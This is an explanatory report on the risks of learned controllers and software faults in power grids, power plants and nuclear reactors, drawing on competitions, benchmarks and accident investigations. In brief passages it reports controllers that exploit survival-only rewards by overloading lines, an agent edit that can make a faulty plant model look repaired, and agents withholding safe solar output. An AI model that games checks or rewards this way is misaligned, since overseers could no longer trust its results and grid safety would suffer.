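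In one track of that round, an automated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times during 24 simulated weeks. Doing nothing earned a score of 0, and completing every week earned 80. The winning team, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, scored 59.26. Every controller failed to complete the same nine weeks, nearly all in winter, when demand was highest. In the other track, which varied the share of renewable energy, a simple program that simulated a fixed list of 200 actions came second with 49.32, just behind Baidu's 51.06. The top ten teams in both tracks all simulated their proposed actions before taking them.

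Learned controllers also had only a small advantage in the 2022 competition's test. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports average scores of about 42 for the best one and 38 for a greedy search, which takes whatever action looks best at that moment.

Researchers have since built a controller that kept the smallest test grid, which has 14 substations, running for an average of 98.4% of a 28-day test. The controller, described in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), simulates sequences of actions before choosing one. The best controller without this look-ahead averaged 91.8%, and doing nothing averaged 10.5%.

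Larger grids are much harder to control. The best standard algorithms that Marchesini and colleagues tested kept the 14-substation grid running for 99% of a month, but lasted at most 28% of a month, or about eight days, on grids with 118 substations. Better methods or more computing time than the 48 hours they allowed would probably improve the result on the larger grids. But real transmission grids can have thousands of substations, and human operators still rearrange these grids by hand.

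A safety shield is ordinary software that simulates each proposed action and blocks any that would break a limit. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one on the 14-substation grid after forcing a line out of service. Without the shield, a plain learned controller lasted 50 of 200 steps on average. With the shield it lasted 158, and a two-level controller with the shield lasted all 200. But even with the shield on, the plain controller's peak line loading averaged 114% of the limit, probably because a shield can block a bad action but can't undo an overload caused by the outage.

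On a larger grid, every version, shielded or not, survived all 200 steps, so that test is no evidence that the shield prevents blackouts. Malik describes this grid as having 118 substations in one passage and 59 lines in another. The line count matches a 36-substation grid in Marchesini and colleagues' list, so the grid probably had fewer than 118 substations. The paper also still contains a note about replacing its figures, which makes it weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

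Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, studied the first ten seconds after a fault. Their controller adjusts devices that change how easily current flows along a line. They tested it on a simplified British grid with 54 nodes and 114 lines, removing one of 105 lines at a time. Their measure of disturbance is, in simplified notation,

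$$\Xi = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(\langle\omega^2\rangle - \langle\omega\rangle^2\right)dt$$

where $\omega$ is a node's deviation from normal frequency, $T$ is ten seconds, and the angle brackets are averages over all nodes, weighted by inertia. The controller reduced $\Xi$ by about 53% on average compared with no control. It made one fault slightly worse, but that fault was minor to begin with.

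This measure is a variance, so it shows how much different parts of the grid swing against each other. If frequency fell by the same amount everywhere, $\Xi$ would be zero even if the country was heading for a blackout. The 53% is therefore encouraging for swings after a line fault, but it is not evidence about the loss of a large power station. The model also fixes every voltage at its normal value, so it cannot reproduce a failure like the one in Spain.

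Grid2Op has different limitations. Its five-minute steps are far too long to show the events in Virginia or Spain, and its demand and generation data are realistic but synthetic. Its line failures come from a random opponent, whereas the N-1 rule requires operators to be ready for the loss of any single component. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the gap between these test grids and real ones a significant challenge. These simulations are more useful for finding out how controllers fail than for predicting how often they would fail on a working grid.

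### Ways a learned controller could go wrong

A controller may meet conditions that were absent from its training. The competitors in 2020 trained on grids with 10% to 30% renewable energy, and some of the test weeks had 32%. Every controller failed to complete the same seven weeks in that track, all of which had either 27% or 32%. But 27% was within the training range, so a high share of renewables seems to be hard to manage in itself. The drop was sharper for Malik's plain controller, which lasted 164 steps in normal conditions and only 50 after an outage of a kind it apparently hadn't trained on, although an outage would make the task harder for any controller.

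The reward used to train a controller may leave out a safety limit. Zetto and colleagues got their best result from a reward that depended only on survival. Such a reward doesn't penalize an overload that ends just before the simulator disconnects the line, even though the heat could damage a real line. Adding a penalty doesn't necessarily solve this. Marchesini and colleagues' controllers overloaded lines despite a penalty. When the researchers added explicit constraints to the training, the overloads got worse and the controller performed poorly even on the smallest grid. For now, it seems safer to enforce such limits with separate equipment than to rely on the controller to learn them.

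A separate check helps less if it uses the same faulty data as the controller. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated a local network with 26 solar installations and requests to raise their output. A request was unsafe if it would push the voltage more than 5% above normal. A conventional safety gate calculated each request's effect from the operator's measurements and records. It approved 3% of unsafe requests when the records were correct, and 42% when the records listed an installation on the wrong one of the network's three phases (the separate circuits that carry alternating current).

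Xia's own gate also read customers' electricity meters and tried out part of each change first, which cut the 42% to 12%. All the requests were chosen to be close to the voltage limit, so the error rates would be lower in ordinary use. Falsified measurements caused the conventional gate to make wrong decisions far more often than record errors did.

Some actions are safe now but cause trouble hours later. Suppose a line will be overloaded by 100 MW from 17:00 to 20:00, and a battery that holds 200 MWh can relieve it. A shield that checks only one five-minute step ahead would approve full discharge 24 times in a row. The battery would be empty at 19:00, with an hour of overload left. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related weakness in a simple rule-based controller, which sometimes did worse with exact demand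 data than with estimates. The paper links this to the way the controller reacts to present demand without managing its battery or accounting for later effects. Malik lists checks over several steps as future work.

Several controllers may also react to one another. Suppose $n$ controllers see the same error $e_t$, such as 10 MW too much power on a line, and each corrects a fraction $k$ of it without knowing about the others. The error at the next step is

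$$e_{t+1} = (1 - nk)\,e_t$$

With $k$ at 0.6, one controller reduces the 10 MW error to 4 MW, then to 1.6 MW. Four identical controllers acting together turn it into a 14 MW error in the other direction, then a 19.6 MW error in the original direction, and the swings keep growing. Each controller would still pass a test if tested alone. A well-designed fleet avoids these swings by coordinating its controllers or having each make smaller corrections.

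*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies the idea to energy markets. In one scenario, trading programs buy electricity in response to a favourable forecast, other programs buy as the price rises, and news coverage of the rise attracts more buyers. In another, pricing programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. The paper cites evidence of herding during oil-price swings and a simulation of collusion among car-charging companies.

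That is some evidence of trouble in markets. The paper offers only an argument about blackouts, because its smart-grid scenarios include no simulation of power flows and no real outage. To cause a blackout, a price bubble would have to change what generators and batteries physically do and get past the grid operator's checks on line flows.

The closest real example involves conventional automation. In August 2019, a lightning strike on the British grid set off poorly damped oscillations in the Hornsea wind farm's voltage controls. The farm lost 737 MW, which contributed to a power outage. The controls were interacting with a weak grid connection, not with competing controllers.

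### Agents built on general-purpose models

Researchers have also tested AI agents on grid engineering, but these agents use general-purpose language models such as GPT and Claude. They aren't narrow AI, so we can learn little from their results about a battery controller or a demand forecaster. Most of the tests also involve studies that engineers do at a desk, with no live equipment.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could find the most dangerous pairs of line failures on a simulated 39-node grid. An agent could test only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average. A simple rule that started with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%, and random choice found 8%. None of the language models tried to fix the problems they found, although they had a tool for it. An operator who relied on GPT-5.5's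 list would have missed most of the worst pairs, but newer models may do better.

Agents did better on the companion benchmark, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026). In one task, they had to repair a computer model of a solar plant whose voltage controls were far too aggressive, and they could change only four settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired it in all ten runs, usually on the first attempt, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in nine. In a second task, agents had to pick out the most dangerous of ten short circuits and test remedies. Commercial AI models succeeded in 70% to 100% of runs, while a small open model always failed. Zhang and colleagues say the benchmark doesn't replace engineers' judgement, and they warn that an unauthorised edit can make a faulty plant model look repaired.

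Xia's experiment comes closest to live control, because the agents' decisions took effect on the simulated network. With the wrong phase in the records and no safety gate, Claude Haiku 5.5 caused voltage violations in 4 of 23 unsafe cases, Sonnet 5.5 in one and Opus 5.5 in none. A script that trusted the records caused violations in 13. The agents did better largely because they usually chose to read the independent meters. They were also cautious, releasing only 68% to 76% of the solar power that was safe to release. The whole network had 8.13 MW of solar capacity, so even the worst of these mistakes would have been a local voltage problem.

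### What learned systems already control

Public information about real deployments is patchy, and companies often call a mix of learned forecasts and ordinary optimisation "AI". These examples give a sense of the scale of deployment.

| System | What the software adjusts | Power at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Hornsdale battery, South Australia (Tesla's Autobidder) | Market bids, which determine charging and discharging | 150 MW in either direction |
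| Home devices in Britain and elsewhere (Kraken) | Charging times of cars and batteries | About 2,000 MW in total, by the company's 2025 figure |
| Gas turbine tuning (Siemens) | How fuel is divided among the burners | One turbine, at most about 600 MW |
| Voltage control trial, Jiangsu, China | Voltage settings at power plants | No direct control of megawatts |

Autobidder bids without a person approving each decision, but the Australian market operator's software sets the battery's output target every five minutes, taking line limits into account. If the battery departed from its target and swung from full charging to full discharging, the balance of supply and demand would change by 300 MW, less than the 456 MW that the state's wind farms lost in 2016. Newer batteries are much larger. The same swing at the Waratah project in New South Wales, planned at 850 MW, would be 1,700 MW, more than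 twice the output of Australia's largest generating unit.

Kraken's total is slightly above 1,800 MW, the largest single loss assumed in British planning rules. The devices are spread over several countries and rarely all draw power at once, so a scheduling error would usually shift far less than the total. Still, a fleet like this deserves the most attention of the four, because it is growing and a single error could reach all of it.

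Turbine tuning is less worrying for the grid. Siemens reported that a learned system cut a turbine's nitrogen oxide emissions by 10% to 15% beyond what its experts had achieved. The system changes how the fuel burns. If it made a bad change, the turbine's protection would probably shut the unit down, and any large grid has to be able to cope with losing one unit.

In Jiangsu, Ruisheng Diao and colleagues (2020) connected a reinforcement-learning system to the provincial control centre, where it received new data every five minutes. Their published results come from simulations based on snapshots of the real grid, so they don't show that the system controlled equipment without approval. Most local voltage control elsewhere still follows fixed rules.

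### Could Gartner's scenario happen?

In Gartner's scenario, a misconfigured predictive model mistakes ordinary demand for instability and isolates parts of the grid or sheds load across regions or whole countries. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) suggest judging an autonomous system by measurable features, including which actions it can take, whether it can commit to them, how fast it acts and how people can override it. Applying these criteria to Gartner's scenario leads to demanding requirements.

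| What the scenario requires | What is known about real grids |
|---|---|
| The model can disconnect customers without approval | Relays with fixed rules can do this, but no grid operator has publicly given a learned system this power |
| One model can reach many regions | Some countries have central emergency schemes, but these follow fixed rules |
| Nothing independent confirms the emergency | Ordinary load-shedding relays measure frequency themselves |
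| Nothing limits the amount | European rules divide automatic shedding into steps of at most 10% of load |
| Operators can't intervene in time | True of any automatic system that acts within seconds |

No grid is publicly known to meet every requirement on the list. The third is perhaps the hardest, because a false emergency in a model's output doesn't change the grid's actual frequency. A rule that blocks load shedding unless local relays also measure low frequency or voltage would prevent most versions of the scenario.

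If a model did have the authority, however, the failure Gartner describes would be physically plausible. Suppose it needlessly disconnected 10 GW of customers on the 100 GW grid from the earlier example. Frequency would start to rise by 0.75 Hz per second. At that rate, it would take 2.4 seconds to reach 61.8 Hz, where generators in the eastern United States may disconnect immediately. Governors would slow the rise, but if too many generators disconnected, the model's mistake would cause a real emergency.

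Conventional automation has already caused something close to the "grid isolation" part of the scenario. In Chile, the protection system on a single line split the national grid, although it used no predictive model and had no authority over whole regions.

A learned system could more plausibly cause a large failure through the central emergency schemes. Uruguay has a national one, in which computers work out in advance which customers or generators to disconnect if a particular line fails. If a company used a learned forecast to calculate how much to disconnect, a misplaced decimal point could make the scheme disconnect far too much. The scheme would still act only after a real line failure, and a fixed cap on the amount disconnected would limit the damage.

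## Can a control error physically wreck a power plant?

Control errors have helped wreck at least two large power plants, in Missouri in 2005 and in Siberia in 2009. Such cases are rare because a plant in trouble normally disconnects from the grid and shuts down before anything breaks. After the North American blackout of 2003, power returned within days, largely because the generators that had shut down were intact, whereas repairing a wrecked plant can take five years.

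### How the machines break

When a generator suddenly loses its connection to the grid, the electrical load no longer slows it, but water or steam keeps pushing the turbine. It speeds up until a valve or gate stops the flow. The force pulling the rotor apart grows with the square of its speed. Fedorov and Petrenya (2021) report in *Научные аспекты техногенной аварии и восстановления Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС* that the turbines at Sayano-Shushenskaya, the Siberian plant, normally turned at 142.8 revolutions per minute and could reach 280 if they sped up unchecked. At that speed, about twice the normal one, the force would be about 3.8 times as great.

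Vibration damages machinery more slowly. It bends metal back and forth, and a small crack grows until the remaining metal can't carry an ordinary load. Overheating weakens turbine blades and breaks down the insulation in a generator. Overfilling mainly threatens plants that store water, because an overflow can wash away the dam.

Connecting a generator to the grid at the wrong moment can break it in a fraction of a second. Its voltage has to rise and fall in time with the grid's. If the two are out of step by an angle $\delta$, the voltage across the switch just before it closes is

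$$\Delta V = 2V\sin(\delta/2)$$

where $V$ is the normal voltage. At 60 degrees the difference already equals the normal voltage, and at 180 degrees it is twice as large. The resulting surge of current wrenches the rotor into line and can crack the shaft. In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 2.25 MW diesel generator by repeatedly disconnecting it and reconnecting it out of step. They were simulating an attack, but a faulty controller could send the same commands.

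### Barriers that don't rely on the normal controls

Many steam turbines have a spring-loaded bolt in the shaft. At about 110% of normal speed the bolt flies outwards and strikes a lever, which releases the oil pressure that holds the steam valves open. Software can't override this trip because it is purely mechanical. Newer turbines often have electronic trips instead, typically with three speed sensors, any two of which can shut the machine down.

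An interlock blocks an action until a condition is met. For example, one type of relay keeps a generator's breaker open until the generator is nearly synchronized with the grid. A hard-wired limit connects a sensor directly to the equipment's power or shutdown circuit, so a float switch can stop a pump even if the computer controlling it has the wrong value for the water level. Reactor protection systems apply the same principle much more strictly.

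Most control faults do far less damage than the two described below. *О требованиях к системам регулирования гидротурбин с позиции обеспечения надежной работы* (Gerasimov, Gurikov and Satsuk, 2024) lists seven Russian hydroelectric plants where faulty turbine governors caused disturbances between 2016 and 2023. None of these faults led to a disaster on the scale of Sayano-Shushenskaya.

### Taum Sauk, 14 December 2005

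The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri stored energy by pumping water to a hilltop reservoir, then releasing it through two turbines with a total capacity of 450 MW. The reservoir had no spillway to carry off excess water, so its safety depended on stopping the pumps in time. Staff controlled the pumps remotely, and nobody was on site during the nightly pumping, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*.

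In 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to reduce leaks and replaced its water-level sensors. It attached the sensor pipes to steel cables rather than bolting them to the concrete, which would have pierced the liner. The sensors measured the water level by the pressure of the water above them. Over the following year the pipes bowed sideways, which raised the sensors and made their readings too low.

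Staff had warning of this. On 27 September 2005 they found the water within four inches of the top of the wall. They stopped using one of the three sensors and added 0.4 feet to the average reading of the other two. In early October they saw the bent pipes, set the pumps to stop when the water was about two feet lower, and planned a repair for the spring. FERC, the plant's federal regulator, did not learn any of this until after the disaster.

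The pipes kept moving, and on the night of 13 December both pumps ran for 20 minutes while the recorded level rose by little more than a foot instead of about three. FERC's staff investigators found that the software recorded the rate of rise but had no alarm for an implausible rate.

At 05:15 the next morning, a remote operator stopped the last pump just before the automatic system would have. Both relied on the same false measurement. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an independent investigation for FERC, found that water was already flowing over the wall.

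| | Height relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|
| Backup probes when installed in 2004 | About 12 and 9 inches below |
| Water level shown when the last pump stopped | 3.3 feet below |
| Actual water level, best estimate | About 8 inches above |
| Backup probes after the collapse | About 5 and 8 inches above |

The dam collapsed almost at once, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. More than a billion gallons of water poured into a state park, washed away the caretaker's house and injured the family of five, Courthouse News reports. Nobody died, but the flood crossed a campground and could have killed many people in summer. The plant did not return to service until 2010.

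The backup probes should have prevented this. They detected water by electrical contact and didn't depend on the faulty sensors. When AmerenUE installed them, either one could stop the pumps. Staff later changed the software so that both had to stay wet for 60 seconds, to avoid false alarms from waves. Someone also raised the probes, which ended up 7 and 4 inches below the top of the nearby wall. That might have looked safe, but the dam had settled unevenly and the wall was about a foot lower elsewhere.

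The height of the probes mattered more than the software change. With one pump running, the water rose about 0.8 inches a minute. If the probes had stayed at their original heights, the pump would have stopped with almost 9 inches to spare, even under the new rule requiring both probes to be wet for a minute. If staff had raised the probes but kept the original rule, the pump would have stopped only after the water was about 5 inches above the lowest part of the wall.

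On the morning before the collapse, with the pumps off, a pressure gauge at the powerhouse showed a water level 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors did. An automatic comparison of the two readings might have caught the error, although the gauge drifted in warm weather and would have caused false alarms in summer.

The overflow at Taum Sauk led to a collapse because of how the dam was built. Hendron and colleagues note that pumping also overfilled the Cabin Creek reservoir in Colorado, which had no spillway either, but its dam survived. That dam had a gentler slope and was made of clean, compacted rock, while Taum Sauk's was steep and contained a lot of sand and finer material that washed away easily.

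### Sayano-Shushenskaya, 17 August 2009

Sayano-Shushenskaya is Russia's largest hydroelectric plant, with ten 640 MW units. On the evening of 16 August 2009, a fire at the Bratsk hydroelectric plant cut its communications with the regional control centre. Bratsk normally did most of the adjusting of Siberia's generation to match changes in demand, and dispatchers moved that job to Sayano-Shushenskaya. At 23:14 they started Unit 2 and made it the lead unit under automatic load control. They considered it the most reliable because workers had serviced it that year, according to Power Magazine's *Investigating the Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydro Power Plant Disaster*.

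Turbines of this type run smoothly at low and high output but shake in between, because the water leaving the turbine forms a rotating vortex that makes the pressure pulsate. According to the official accident report, as cited by Water Power Magazine, operation of Unit 2 was acceptable up to 265 MW and from 570 to 640 MW, but unacceptable from 265 to 570 MW. A unit that follows changes in demand has to cross this range whenever it moves between low and high output.

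Unit 2 crossed the range five times during the night. Its output then fell from 605 MW at 08:00 to 475 MW at 08:13, and it was in the middle of its sixth crossing when the cover over the turbine broke loose. Water threw about 1,700 tonnes of machinery upwards and flooded the hall, killing 75 people.

Eighty steel studs, each 8 cm thick, had held the cover down. Fedorov and Petrenya, who took part in the official inquiry, write that most of the broken studs had failed from fatigue. On average, old cracks covered about 65% of the broken surface. Six studs had undamaged threads, which suggests that their nuts were missing when the cover came off.

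The flood cut off the plant's own power supply, and the intake gates upstream of the turbines couldn't close automatically. Staff climbed the dam in the dark to close them by hand, and it took more than an hour to stop the water entering through Unit 2, according to Engineering New Zealand's *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022). The plant lost all 6,400 MW of its capacity. Workers restarted the least damaged units in 2010 and finished replacing all ten at the end of 2014.

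### How much blame does the automation deserve?

The official inquiry found that the load changes at Sayano-Shushenskaya were more than the plant could handle. The resulting pressure changes broke the studs. According to JEPIC's *ロシア：サヤノ・シュシェンスコエ水力における爆発事故の調査結果を発表* (2009), a Japanese summary of the findings, the plant usually handled only 20% of the region's load adjustments, while Bratsk handled 80%.

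Prosecutors focused on the people who had kept Unit 2 running. Its vibration had reached 840 micrometres, more than five times the limit of 160. In 2014 a court convicted seven of the plant's staff. The Investigative Committee of the Russian Federation's *In Khakassia sentence passed in Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP accident* states that the chief engineer knew the vibration was over the limit and kept using the unit, and that two monitoring staff deliberately overrated its condition.

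Power Magazine's account, written by relay engineers, gives the automation a more direct role. It says that the load controller set Unit 2's output within the rough range at 08:13, and that the operators didn't object. A vibration monitor was working, but the plant had not formally accepted it for use, so staff weren't allowed to rely on its data.

The controller seems to have worked as designed, and nothing suggests that it took vibration into account. If it had kept Unit 2 out of the rough range that morning, the cover would probably have held longer, but the studs were so badly cracked that it might well have failed at the next startup. Fedorov and Petrenya count 210 crossings of rough ranges under automatic group control, only six of them on the day of the accident, so the automation may have helped wear out the studs long before the final night. It was probably a contributing cause,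 but poor maintenance and the decision to keep running a badly vibrating turbine are more to blame.

Frank Hamill, a hydropower engineer, suspects a different control error. In *Sayano Shushenskaya 2009 Accident Update* (2020), he argues that the gates controlling the flow into the turbine closed too quickly. The water below the turbine would have kept moving away, leaving a pocket of vapour. When the pocket collapsed, the water would have rushed back and struck the turbine from underneath. By his rough calculation, this could happen if the gates took less than about six seconds to close fully. Engineering New Zealand gives 10 to 15 seconds as the typical closing time.

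This theory would help explain why Units 7 and 9 were also wrecked, which the official report did not explain. Hamill also points out that none of the official findings discuss how fast the gates closed. But he called the idea speculative when he first proposed it in 2010, and a recording from a nearby seismic station counts against it. Science First Hand's *The Symphony of Catastrophes* reports that the recording showed no hydraulic impact, only small vibrations that began 2.7 seconds before the cover broke loose. Fatigue is the better-supported explanation for Unit 2, although what finally broke the weakened studs is less certain.

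### The barriers that failed

| Barrier | Taum Sauk | Sayano-Shushenskaya |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the normal controls | Used a water level about 4 feet too low | Allowed operation in the rough range |
| Independent automatic shutdown | Probes too high, and both had to be wet | Vibration monitor not part of the protection system |
| Last physical defence | No spillway | Intake gates couldn't close automatically |

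The rebuilt Sayano-Shushenskaya plant has a vibration monitor with three redundant channels in its protection system. Fedorov and Petrenya describe this as a world first for hydropower.

### What if a learned system set the operating point?

Companies already use learned systems to tune conventional plants, but usually within narrow limits. GE Vernova's Autonomous Tuning, a product similar to the Siemens gas-turbine system mentioned earlier, adjusts the flame temperature and the division of fuel among the burners to reduce emissions and pressure pulsations. A separate protection system shuts the turbine down if it spins too fast, its exhaust gets too hot or its flame goes out, regardless of the tuning software's commands.

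These limits work well against a single bad setting, but fatigue builds up over many settings that each seem acceptable. Engineers often estimate it with Miner's rule:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times a part has experienced a given stress, and $N_i$ is the number of times it can survive that stress. The part is likely to fail when $D$ reaches about 1. Suppose a turbine's studs can survive 1,000 crossings of the rough range. They would last almost three years at one crossing a day, but only 50 days at 20 a day. A learned system rewarded for following demand closely could choose 20 crossings a day without breaking any limit on output. Its owners would also need to limit the number of crossings or penalize wear in its reward.

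A similar problem could arise with a reservoir. AmerenUE's staff told the Associated Press that the company filled Taum Sauk as high as possible because every extra foot of water was worth money. Training a system to maximise revenue would also reward it for keeping the reservoir as full as possible, so it might use up the safety margin every night. The same faulty sensors could also give it false readings. But learned software could help by detecting that the water level was rising too slowly for the amount of pumping. At Taum Sauk, a simple alarm based on the pumps' normal rate could have detected this about six hours before the collapse.

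## Can a software fault cause a nuclear accident?

A software fault could cause a nuclear accident, but only if several other things failed as well, and there is no public record of one melting the fuel of a power reactor. Software has shut reactors down unnecessarily, and in Canada a software error damaged a reactor's cooling circuit. The nuclear reaction is fairly easy to stop, but pumps must then keep the fuel cool for days, and most of those pumps need electricity. A fault that cut off the plant's power would therefore be more dangerous than most faults that sped up the reaction.

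### From a shutdown to a release

In an automatic shutdown, or scram, rods that absorb neutrons move into the reactor core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Each US reactor averages less than one unplanned scram a year, and a scram does not damage the fuel.

Fuel damage begins when the fuel gets too little water. The metal tubes around it overheat and burst, which lets radioactive gases into the cooling circuit, and at higher temperatures the fuel melts. Radioactive material reaches the public only if it then escapes both the cooling circuit and the containment, the thick-walled building around the reactor.

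Any of these steps can happen without the next. At the Pickering station in Ontario in 1994, a broken valve part led to a cracked pipe and a loss of coolant. Charlebois, Clarke and colleagues report in *The 1994 Loss of Coolant Incident at Pickering NGS* that the reactor shut itself down, emergency cooling started, and no abnormal radioactivity escaped. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment held nearly all of the radioactive material. Only a few accidents, such as Fukushima in 2011, have led to a large release.

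### What happens after a wrong command

A reactor's normal controls continuously adjust its power, water flow and pressure. A separate protection system acts only when the reactor reaches a safety limit, whatever the normal controls are doing.

Suppose faulty control software in a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, starts pulling the control rods out of the core. Power rises and the fuel gets hotter. Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which slows the rise. If power still reaches about 109% of its normal maximum, a typical limit, the protection system opens the circuit breakers that feed the electromagnets holding up the rods. The rods then fall into the core under their own weight in two or three seconds. The faulty software can't stop them because it can't keep the magnets powered.

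The protection system works only if it doesn't depend on whatever caused the controls to fail. At Taum Sauk, the automatic pump control and the remote operator both relied on the same false water-level reading. Nuclear plant designers avoid this problem by giving the protection system its own logic and power supplies, and several sensors for each important measurement.

At the Bruce nuclear station in Ontario, two computers regulate the power of each reactor, and one or both have stalled at times. Some of these stalls led to a loss of regulation, meaning that the computers no longer controlled the reactor's power properly. If both computers stall, the power should automatically step down. If that fails, either of two separate shutdown systems can stop the reaction.

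Chernobyl is the major exception to the rule that the reaction is easy to stop. In 1986 the reaction itself destroyed the reactor. Its power rose as its water boiled, its operators had disabled several protections, and its shutdown rods were designed in a way that briefly increased the reaction as they entered the core. In most other power reactors, boiling reduces the power. The fast, simple shutdown described above therefore depends on the reactor's design, but most reactors running today have a design that allows it.

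### Why a stopped reactor still needs cooling

When uranium atoms split, most of the fragments are radioactive and keep releasing heat as they decay. No control system can switch this decay heat off. The table gives typical values for a reactor that has run at full power for many months, with a thermal output of 3,000 MW (enough to generate about 1,000 MW of electricity).

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water it can boil away |
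|---|---|---|---|
| Just after | About 6.5% | 195 MW | 310 tonnes an hour |
| One hour | About 1.5% | 45 MW | 72 tonnes an hour |
| One day | About 0.5% | 15 MW | 24 tonnes an hour |

The last column comes from dividing the heat $P$ by the energy $L$ needed to turn a kilogram of boiling water into steam, about 2.26 megajoules at normal pressure:

$$\text{water boiled per second} = \frac{P}{L}$$

Heat of 45 MW boils away 20 kg of water a second. If 100 tonnes of boiling water stood above the fuel an hour after shutdown and nobody replaced what boiled away, the top of the fuel would be exposed in roughly an hour and a half. A day after shutdown, the same amount of water would last more than four hours.

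A successful scram cuts the reactor's heat output by more than nine-tenths within seconds, but the remaining heat can still melt the core. Operators have to remove that heat for days, and they have more time to fix a failed pump as the fuel cools.

### Software faults at Bruce, Browns Ferry and Hatch

The most serious of the well-documented software faults occurred at Unit 4 of the Bruce A station on 23 January 1990. Canadian reactors of this type refuel while running, so a computer-controlled machine clamps onto the end of a pressurised fuel channel to change the fuel. While the machine was still clamped on, a software error released the brakes on the bridge supporting it. The machine dropped and damaged the end of the channel, and about 12 tonnes of heavy water, which carries heat away from the fuel, leaked out.

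The leak was small enough for the station to keep the fuel cooled, and the reactor building contained the water. The protection system could stop the reaction but couldn't have prevented the leak, because the software had broken the cooling circuit directly.

On 19 August 2006, an overloaded data network stopped both recirculation pumps, which push water through the core, at the same time at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama, according to an information notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2007). The pumps' speed controllers shared the network with other plant equipment. Each device on such a network has to process every message broadcast to it, including those meant for other devices, and too much traffic can make a device freeze.

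Both pump controllers froze, and so did a controller for equipment that purifies water. Tests confirmed that the existing network could carry enough traffic to freeze the pump controllers, but the plant's owner couldn't find out where the traffic came from. The purifier's controller may have flooded the network, or it may have frozen because of traffic from somewhere else.

A boiling water reactor can become unstable when its power is high and its water flow is low, so the operators followed their procedures and shut the reactor down by hand (a manual scram). In a letter to Congress, the NRC (2007) wrote that the reactor was at 40% power at that point and that the pumps had no safety role. The manual scram was the barrier in this case, but the protection system could have shut the reactor down automatically if it had become unstable first. The owner disconnected the pump controllers from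 the network before restarting the reactor and later installed firewalls. The NRC warned that the consequences of a similar event elsewhere would depend on which devices were on the network.

Hatch Unit 2 in Georgia shut down on 7 March 2008 after an engineer installed a software update on an office computer. Krebs (2008) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that the update synchronised data with one of the plant's control systems. When the computer restarted, it reset the control system's data. According to Krebs, the safety systems mistook the missing data for a drop in the cooling water.

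The plant's own notification, in NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), contradicts that last part. It records a real loss of feedwater, the water that replaces what the reactor boils away. The reactor scrammed when the water level fell to 3 inches above the zero mark on the gauge. The level kept falling to about 60 inches below zero, and the top of the fuel was at about 150 inches below. The water therefore fell about 40% of the way from the scram level to the top of the fuel.

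The two accounts are consistent if the reset disturbed equipment that supplied the feedwater. The notification is better evidence about the water level, but the plant filed it on the day of the event, before anyone had found the cause. Two backup injection systems started automatically when the water level reached 35 inches below zero, and they restored the level. The flow from one of them oscillated until operators took manual control. The automatic scram, the backup injection and the operators' manual control all worked as barriers at Hatch.

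All three faults began in ordinary equipment outside the protection system, and all the software followed fixed rules. The faults are good evidence that a plant can survive failures in its normal controls, but much weaker evidence that it can survive a fault in the protection system's software.

### Why four channels can share one bug

A digital protection system often has four channels, each with its own sensors and processor, and shuts the reactor down if any two of them detect a problem. One broken channel can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause a false one. The system fails to act only if at least three channels fail. If each channel independently has a chance $p$ of failing when needed, the chance that the system fails is

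$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx 4p^3$$

With $p$ at 1 in 1,000, the chance of a system failure is 4 in a billion. If 5% of channel failures affect all four channels at once, it rises to about 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, which is 12,500 times as high.

For software, 5% is probably too optimistic, because identical programs that receive nearly identical measurements will make the same mistake at the same moment. Extra copies protect the plant from a broken processor, but not from an error in the program or in the engineers' idea of what it should do.

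Shutdown equipment has failed in this way before, though the cause was mechanical. In February 1983, the protection system at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey correctly signaled a shutdown, but both breakers that should have released the control rods stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. The NRC later required separate equipment to deal with a failed emergency shutdown.

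The usual remedy is diversity, which means doing the same safety job in a different way, but this is hard to achieve. *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a review by the US National Research Council, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission not to rely on different programming languages, design teams or suppliers to provide diversity. Separate teams can still misread the same requirement or mishandle the same difficult case.

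An experiment published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986 supports this. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than expected by chance. The programmers were students, so the result may not apply exactly to professional nuclear software, but it is a strong reason not to multiply the failure rates of separately written programs as if their failures were independent.

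Diversity is more convincing when the backup measures something different or contains no software. For example, one system might scram the reactor when neutron readings are high and another when pressure is high. Sizewell B in England has a computer-based protection system backed up by one that uses magnetic logic instead of software. Canadian reactors can stop the reaction either by dropping rods or by injecting a neutron-absorbing liquid.

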